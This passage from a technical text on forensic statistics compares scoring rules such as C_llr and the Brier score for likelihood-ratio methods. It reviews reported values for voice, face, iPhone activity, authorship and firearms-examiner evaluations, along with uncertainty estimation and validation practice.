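Selten (1998) objects in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* that the logarithmic rule is hypersensitive to small differences between very small probabilities. A theory that gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs once, even if the true probability was tiny and the theory is otherwise excellent.

This objection has some force for probabilities that people use as they stand, but the user of an LR still has to multiply it by prior odds. At even odds, LRs of 1/100 and one in a million both leave H1 with a probability below 1%. A user who starts from odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of H1 ends up at 100 to 1 in favour with the first LR and 100 to 1 against with the second. The two LRs lead this user to opposite conclusions, yet a rule that treats them as nearly equal gives them almost the same score.

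Selten also requires neutrality. As Bickel explains it, the expected loss should be the same if the true probability and the forecaster's stated probability are swapped. Selten proved that only the quadratic rule has this property. Suppose the true probability of H1 is 1% and the method's LR implies 0.01%. The expected loss under the logarithmic rule is 0.052 bits, but it is 0.014 bits if the two probabilities are swapped. The rescaled Brier rule gives 0.0004 in both cases.

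The asymmetry is useful in forensic work because overstated LRs can lead users to worse decisions than they would have made without the evidence. The first method overstates the evidence against H1, while the second understates it. The two rules also differ in the earlier example with three grades of resemblance, where the correct LRs were 6, 1 and 1/6. A method that reported the square roots of these LRs had an expected C_llr of 0.77, and one that reported their cubes had 1.08. Their rescaled Brier scores are 0.703 and 0.696, so the Brier rule ranks the cubes slightly ahead. The cubes turn an LR of 6 into 216, whereas the square roots turn it into 2.4, and only the exaggerated LRs can leave users worse off than if they had relied on their prior alone. Even a method that reported certainty for high and low resemblance would have a rescaled Brier score of 0.700, slightly better than that of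 the square roots.

An earlier critic, Friedman, wanted rules to favour whichever report lies closer to the forecaster's belief. Bickel recounts that the quadratic and spherical rules do this for some measure of distance, and that Friedman conjectured that the logarithmic rule does not do it for any. If a forecaster believes 10%, a report of 1% is closer in probability than a report of 20%, but its expected logarithmic penalty is higher, 0.68 bits against 0.52. This is less surprising in terms of odds. The belief is 1 to 9, so a report of 1% misstates the odds by a factor of 11, and a report of 20% by a factor of only 2.25. Robert Nau replied to Friedman that the extra requirement is hard to justify.

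The practical complaint about C_llr is that rare errors dominate the average. In an earlier example, a single LR of 10^−40 raised C_llr from 0.10 to 0.76, but it would have raised the rescaled Brier score by at most 0.02. The Brier score therefore describes the method better if a mislabelled recording caused the error, but it could easily hide a real weakness in the method. Computing both scores takes little effort, and a C_llr far above the Brier score is a reason to look for a few very bad LRs.

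Gneiting and Raftery mention an argument by the forecasting researcher Robert Winkler that symmetric rules, which treat all outcomes alike, do not always reward skill appropriately. Brümmer keeps the rule symmetric and changes the prior instead. With the logarithmic rule, this leads to the ECE plot.

### An argument that needs three outcomes

Textbooks often favour the logarithmic rule because it is local, meaning that the penalty depends only on the probability given to what happened. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill with proving in the 1960s that no other proper rule has this property, provided the penalty is a smooth function of that probability. He shows that the smoothness condition is unnecessary.

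Suppose there are three possible speakers and the first is the caller. One method gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and another gives 52%, 48% and 0%. The Brier penalty adds up the squared distances for all three outcomes, so it is 0.375 for the first method and 0.461 for the second. The second method does worse although it gives the caller a higher probability. Bickel remarks that students would probably find such a result unfair in an exam.

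A scoring rule is local if it ignores how probability is divided among the false hypotheses. With two hypotheses, every rule is local, because the probability of the false hypothesis is always 1 minus that of the true one. Locality is therefore no reason to prefer C_llr to a Brier score in the two-hypothesis case. It matters only for extensions of C_llr to several speakers or activities.

### Accuracy, ROC area and calibration error

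Many evaluations use measures that are not strictly proper. Accuracy is 1 minus the zero-one error, so it ignores the strength of the LRs.

The ROC curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of H1-true comparisons with LRs above it against the share of H2-true comparisons with LRs above it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen H1-true comparison has a higher LR than a randomly chosen H2-true one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Like the equal error rate, it depends only on the order of the LRs.

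Expected calibration error, which is popular in machine learning, instead measures the size of the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The tester sorts the stated probabilities into bins, finds the gap between the average probability in each bin and the share of its comparisons in which H1 is true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of comparisons. A value of 0 means perfect calibration.

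The table applies all three to the graded-resemblance example at even prior odds.

| Reported LRs | Accuracy | ROC area | Calibration error | C_llr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 1, 1/6 (correct) | 75% | 0.825 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2.4, 1, 0.41 (square roots) | 75% | 0.825 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 36, 1, 1/36 (squares) | 75% | 0.825 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 216, 1, 1/216 (cubes) | 75% | 0.825 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Always 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |

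Accuracy and ROC area are the same for the first four methods, even though one of them leaves its users worse informed than they were before using it. Calibration error distinguishes the correct LRs from the distorted ones, but it is zero for the method that always reports an LR of 1.

In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) base their argument against calibration metrics on this last problem. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate gets a perfect calibration score.

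Researchers often try to fix this by reporting accuracy or ROC area alongside calibration error. Ferrer and Ramos object that two separate measures cannot show which system is better when each system wins on one of them. In the table, the method with squared LRs has an accuracy of 75% and a calibration error of 0.08, while the earlier method that reports only 1.86 or 1/1.86 has an accuracy of 65% and no calibration error. A strictly proper score can rank the two methods because it measures both faults in the same unit. The method with squared LRs has the better C_llr, 0.84 against 0.93.

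They conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be useful, and that developers should measure it only to decide whether to recalibrate. For that purpose they recommend measuring how much recalibration reduces a proper score. C_llr-cal is an early version of this measure. If nobody can change the system, they see no practical use for a calibration figure.

That last step goes too far for forensic LRs. A method with an excellent C_llr can still mislead a court whose prior odds are far from even. It would help that court to know that the method's strong LRs are overstated, even if the laboratory could not correct them. The main argument still holds, because an uninformative method could pass a validation based on calibration error alone.

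### The ordinary mean log score

Forecasting studies and machine learning papers often report a mean log score, or cross-entropy, which is similar to C_llr but weights the two classes by their frequency in the data instead of equally.

Suppose H1 is true in 10% of cases. A forecaster who always says 10% has a mean log score of 0.47 bits. That would be a respectable C_llr, but the C_llr of these forecasts is 1.

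Suppose a method's LRs are always 10 or 1/10 and are correct. Its expected C_llr is 0.44 whatever the base rate. If a user combines these LRs with the 10% base rate, the mean log score of the resulting probabilities is 0.24 bits. Dividing this by the prior entropy of 0.47 bits, as in the normalisation described earlier, gives 0.52. This differs from the C_llr of 0.44 because the normalised score applies to users who start from 10%, while C_llr applies to users who start from 50%.

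## Values reported for real methods

Researchers who obtain a C_llr of 0.3 often do not know whether that is a good result. Van Lierop and colleagues therefore collected C_llr values from the forensic literature to find out what a laboratory can expect.

### The 2024 review

The reviewers searched for English-language publications from April 2006, when the journal article by Brümmer and du Preez appeared, to October 2022. They included automated and semi-automated methods and excluded human experts who report LRs. Of the 136 publications they found, 80 reported a C_llr, sometimes only through an ECE plot. Forty-five of those 80 also reported C_llr-min. In the other 35, readers cannot tell whether a poor score comes from weak evidence or from LRs of the wrong size.

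Many publications contain several C_llr values. The reviewers chose those from data and conditions that most resembled casework. If a study tried several models on the same data, they took the best value. This left 95 values.

| Evidence | Publications reporting C_llr | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voices | 93% | 0.0002 to 0.98 |
| Faces | 86% | 0.12 to 1.66 |
| Glass, paint and other materials | 81% | mostly below 0.4 |
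| DNA | 0% | none |

Half of the publications on fingermarks reported C_llr. All eight publications on writing style also reported it, but these came from the same author or team. C_llr values for signatures were mostly around 0.6.

The fields differ roughly as one would expect, since the chemistry of glass separates sources better than a signature does. But scores vary so widely within each field that the averages give little guidance. A method whose LRs always favoured the true hypothesis, and with equal strength, would need LRs of about 7,200 to score 0.0002. At the other extreme, the best score on one set of faces was 1.66, so at prior odds of 1 even the best model there was worse than having no evidence. The reviewers call the outcome disappointing because it does not show what a good C_llr is.

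The number of publications on LR methods rose over the years, but the share reporting C_llr did not. That share fell after 2018, partly because more of the new work was on DNA. Existing users of C_llr were probably publishing more, while few other researchers were adopting it.

### Why DNA analysts do without it

DNA analysis was the third-largest field in the review, and its practitioners have long used LRs, but they do not use C_llr. Van Lierop and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, plenty of clean DNA from one person gives LRs so large that C_llr is practically zero. An LR of one million in favour of the truth receives a penalty of only 0.0000014 bits. Second, few earlier papers used C_llr, so later researchers may have overlooked it.

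The first reason does not apply to the whole field. Many of the DNA publications concern software such as STRmix and EuroForMix, which analysts use for difficult samples, including mixtures of several people's DNA. LRs for such samples can be modest, and C_llr could then reveal errors in their size. DNA laboratories test their software, but usually with ROC curves, false-positive rates or rates of misleading evidence. The reviewers found no measure in use there that specifically checks calibration.

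*A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) uses posterior cross-entropy, a close relative of C_llr, to compare methods for the "rare type match problem". This problem, familiar from DNA work, arises when a trace and a suspect share a characteristic that does not occur in the reference database.

### Why values from different studies are hard to compare

The difficulty of the test material can affect C_llr more than the choice of method does. The authorship method described below has a C_llr of 0.22 on chat logs and 0.89 on academic papers. A laboratory that tested it only on chat logs would seem to have a far better method than one that tested it only on papers.

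Test material may also differ from casework. Van Lierop and colleagues had to judge which data were "forensically relevant", and they acknowledge that another organisation or jurisdiction might judge differently.

Reporting only the best model makes results look better than they are. Suppose ten models are equally good, and chance moves their scores up or down independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the ten scores will then be about 0.08 too low on average. When models are tested on the same comparisons, chance affects their scores in similar ways, so the real effect is usually smaller. The review cannot remove this bias, because it also takes the best value for each dataset.

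### How uncertain a C_llr is

C_llr is half the sum of two averages, so the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average applies. If s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the penalties in the two classes, then

standard error = ½ √(s1²/N1 + s2²/N2)

In the earlier test with eight comparisons, C_llr was 0.58 and the penalties in each class had a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives a standard error of 0.25. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors each way, from 0.08 to 1.08, so the test cannot show whether the method is excellent or useless. With 400 comparisons of each kind and the same spread of penalties, the interval would run from 0.53 to 0.63.

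Bootstrapping gives an interval without the formula. A computer draws comparisons at random from the test, with replacement, until it has a new test of the same size, and calculates C_llr again. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Neither approach can account for an extremely misleading LR that did not occur in the test.

Both also assume that the comparisons are independent, which is rarely true. With two recordings from each of 100 speakers, every speaker appears in 396 of the 19,800 different-speaker pairs. One person with an unusual voice can therefore produce many misleading LRs. A better bootstrap draws speakers instead of pairs and uses the comparisons among the speakers drawn.

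*Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* reports the average result over 1,000 bootstrap repetitions. Each repetition redraws the phone models and the places where people carried the phones, then takes the matching data. The participants stay the same every time, so the procedure doesn't measure how much the result depends on who was recruited.

A standard deviation reported with a C_llr may cover only some sources of variation. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* reports standard deviations between 0.001 and 0.026 over five runs of each analysis. These show how much the score varies because of a random step in the method, but not how much it would change with texts by other authors.

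### Activities from iPhone traces

An investigator may want to know whether a phone's owner was driving or sitting at home at a certain time. In the iPhone study, fourteen people each carried up to four iPhones at once while performing 19 activities, such as cycling and kicking a punching bag. The researchers divided the phones' stored movement records into one-minute intervals and built an LR method for each of the 171 pairs of activities. They tested each method on people whose data they had not used to build it.

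C_llr was below 1 for 167 of the 171 pairs. The four exceptions were train against tram, lift up against lift down, punching against kicking, and punching against dragging. For train against tram, C_llr was 1.02 and C_llr-min was 0.94, so C_llr was high mostly because the traces barely differ.

The researchers also compared several machine-learning programs for producing the scores. These are the results with logistic regression as the calibration method:

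| Program | Accuracy | Mean C_llr | Pairs with C_llr below 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CatBoost | 85.0% | 0.50 | 98% |
| Random Forest | 86.6% | 0.61 | 85% |
| XGBoost | 86.2% | 0.76 | 68% |
| Single decision tree | 83.3% | 1.31 | 43% |

Someone choosing by accuracy would have picked Random Forest. XGBoost also beat CatBoost on accuracy, yet for almost a third of the pairs its LRs were no better than having no evidence. The researchers attributed this to calibration. One likely cause is that they fitted the calibration to the program's scores on its own training data. A program that has partly memorised its training examples looks more reliable on them than it will on new people.

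Testing the method on an iPhone model missing from the training data raised C_llr by 0.04 on average and by 0.19 in the worst case. A new carrying position made no significant difference.

A further demonstration used recorded data arranged into a 26-minute story in which someone takes a tram, attacks another person and runs away. The program identified the right group of activities for 24 of the 26 minutes, but missed the two minutes of kicking and punching.

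### Authorship of disputed texts

The 2026 authorship study tests LambdaG, a method from *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024). LambdaG hides the words that carry the topic and keeps the grammatical pattern. For each word of the disputed text, it then computes the ratio of the word's probability under a model of the suspected author to its probability under models built from other people's writing. The sum of the logarithms of these ratios has the form of a log LR.

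These raw scores mostly favour the right hypothesis, but they are far too large. Many lie between 50 and 100 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where 4 means an LR of 10,000. A single score of 50 in favour of the wrong hypothesis incurs a penalty of 166 bits. The scores' C_llr was above 1 in all twelve collections of texts first used to test LambdaG.

The researchers attribute the problem to repetition. LambdaG adds up the evidence from each word as if it were independent, but a habit that has already appeared ten times adds little evidence when it appears again. They tried two simple corrections. The first divides the score by the square root of the number of words and punctuation marks in the disputed text. The second, called the Hapax Correction after the linguistic term for words that occur only once, multiplies the score by the share of those words and marks that occur only once. Unlike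 logistic regression, neither correction needs a separate set of texts for calibration. The table gives C_llr for five of the fifteen collections.

| Texts | Logistic regression | Square root | Hapax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat logs | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Academic papers | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

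Both corrections multiply the log LR by a positive number, so they never change which hypothesis it favours. The raw and corrected scores therefore make the same errors at an LR threshold of 1, and accuracy would not reflect any of this improvement.

The Hapax Correction did at least as well as logistic regression in 45% of tests, with each collection counting equally. Logistic regression sometimes scored above 1 on emails and tweets, probably because it was trained on only 40 or 60 examples. It sometimes scored below 0.005 on long emails, but that test had only about 20 comparisons of each kind. The Dutch procedure for limiting LRs allows LRs of at most about 20 from an error-free test of that size, and a method that never reported stronger evidence than that could not score below 0.07.

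### Faces in surveillance video

In *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (2024), Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues used a 2015 European proficiency test with 17 comparisons between police photographs and surveillance footage. Eighteen people had already taken the test. The researchers tried three face recognition programs, with several ways of choosing which video frames to compare.

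ArcFace, Facenet and QMagFace had all performed well on standard collections of faces. On this footage, ArcFace's best C_llr was close to 1, so its LRs were almost useless. Facenet reached 0.8. QMagFace, which takes image quality into account, scored 0.26 when the researchers weighted the frames by quality and 0.13 when they paired images that shared features such as pose and expression. The human participants scored about 0.46.

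Choosing good frames mainly strengthened correct evidence. In one analysis, the average LR for images of the same person was 1.7 with all pairs of images and 10.2 with the best tenth. Counting errors would not capture much of this gain. The average LR for images of different people stayed near 0.03. Calibrated LRs for different people would average 1, which suggests that these LRs were biased towards "different people", although rare large LRs missing from the sample could also explain the low average.

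The researchers then sharpened the images with CodeFormer, a program that restores blurred faces. Automatic quality scores went up, but C_llr got worse. The researchers suspect that the program adds plausible details that do not belong to the person in the video.

The comparison with human experts is weak evidence. If the penalties varied as much as in the eight-comparison example, a C_llr from 17 comparisons would have a standard error of about 0.17. The 0.13 figure is also the best of many combinations.

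### Examiners who answer in words

Many human examiners report a verbal conclusion instead of an LR. American firearms examiners commonly choose between "identification", three grades of "inconclusive", and "elimination". *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (Ypma, 2024) shows how to calculate an LR for each conclusion from tests in which the truth is known. The table uses the paper's figures from a large study of bullets.

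| Conclusion | Same gun | Different guns | LR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | 1,076 | 20 | 109 |
| Inconclusive A | 127 | 268 | 1 |
| Inconclusive B | 125 | 848 | 1/3 |
| Inconclusive C | 36 | 745 | 1/10 |
| Elimination | 41 | 961 | 1/12 |
| Other | 24 | 49 | 1 |

Examiners said "identification" for 75% of the same-gun pairs and 0.7% of the different-gun pairs, which gives an LR of 109.

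The error rate for these answers depends on how the tester treats "inconclusive". For bullets from different guns, it is 0.7% if inconclusive answers do not count as errors, 2% if the tester counts only identifications and eliminations, and 65% if inconclusive answers count as errors. Warren, Handley and Sheets (2024), in *Cross entropy and log likelihood ratio cost as performance measures*, avoid this choice by adapting C_llr to verbal scales. They give every answer an LR and calculate the penalty from it. With the LRs in the table, the bullet examiners have a C_llr of 0.42.

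Warren and colleagues also examined whether fine scales are worthwhile. They found that cutting five or six categories to three raised the cross-entropy in published test results, and concluded that the extra categories were justified. In the bullet data, merging the inconclusive and "other" answers likewise raises C_llr, from 0.42 to 0.46. Merging categories can never lower C_llr when the LRs come from the same counts, so the fact that it rose proves little, but the size of the rise shows how much information the finer scale adds.

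The literal meanings of the examiners' conclusions do not match these LRs. Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, points out that an examiner who reports "identification" claims a probability of 1, while one who reports "inconclusive" draws no conclusion. Taken literally, the 20 false identifications would make C_llr infinite. In the bullet study, however, the merged category has an LR of about 1/3, so in practice "inconclusive" favours different guns.

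The LR for a verbal conclusion also varies with the material. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found an LR of 0.31 for "inconclusive" with one model of pistol and 0.018 with another. For "identification" they found an overall LR of 177, with a 95% interval from 71 to more than 1,000. Rosenblum and colleagues later argued that the study misused a statistical method, which badly biased its interpretation of the evidence.

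Across fields, Ypma's LRs for "identification" range from 6 for types of bloodstain pattern to 376 for fingerprints. Experts and the public expect a fingerprint identification to have an LR above 100,000. Ypma calls his figures ballpark estimates, partly because several studies deliberately chose difficult pairs. If a study used only the hardest 1% of different-source pairs, and examiners would have made no errors on the rest, its LR would be 100 times too low.

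Morrison (2025), in a commentary on the work of Warren and colleagues, welcomes the use of LRs but considers their LRs unsuitable for a particular case. The LRs pool the answers of many examiners, and the examiner in court may be much better or worse than average. The test items may also be easier or harder than those in the case. Such differences in difficulty may explain why Warren and colleagues obtained four different C_llr values from four sets of cartridge cases. The examiners also knew they were taking a test. In another experiment, examiners answered "inconclusive" much more often when they recognised a disguised test than when they mistook it for real casework.

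Morrison proposes starting from the pooled results and updating them with disguised tests of the individual examiner, under conditions like those of the case. This would give an LR for that examiner's conclusion, though collecting the data could take years. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* (2024) raises the more basic objection that this approach fits the LR to whatever data are available. It argues that forensic scientists should first decide which LR the case needs, and then look for data to support it.

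### Validation and shared test data

Guidance on validation calls for more than one measure. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) gives recommendations for testing a method and presenting the results to a court. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's guide sets no pass mark, but its measures for judging whether a method is good enough for casework include C_llr, its two parts, devPAV and the rate of misleading evidence. The guide also lists several graphs, including the ECE plot and the Tippett plot, which shows how often the LRs exceed each value under each hypothesis.

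The only limit that van Lierop and colleagues mention is that C_llr should be below 1, which is a weak requirement. In the Dutch institute's demonstration, well-calibrated LRs have a C_llr of 0.51. Multiplying them all by 100 raises C_llr to 2.00, which is above the limit. Squaring them raises it only to 0.61, which is well below the limit even though every LR now overstates the evidence.

A stricter limit on C_llr would reject the wrong methods. A well-calibrated method with a C_llr of 0.9 provides only weak evidence but does not mislead the court, while a method with a C_llr of 0.3 may still overstate the strength of the evidence. It makes more sense to set a firm limit on miscalibration and let the court decide whether to hear weak evidence.

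Van Lierop and colleagues call for public benchmarks (shared datasets with fixed testing rules) so that scores can be compared. Forensic voice comparison already has one, forensic_eval_01, which reproduces the conditions of a real case. Several groups have used it to test commercial and research systems, including Batvox, Nuance, Phonexia and VOCALISE.

A benchmark represents only the conditions it contains, and developers who use it repeatedly may tune their methods to it. It also goes out of date. The iPhone researchers' published data cover only four models, and the researchers expect that police and forensic agencies will have to work together to keep adding new ones.
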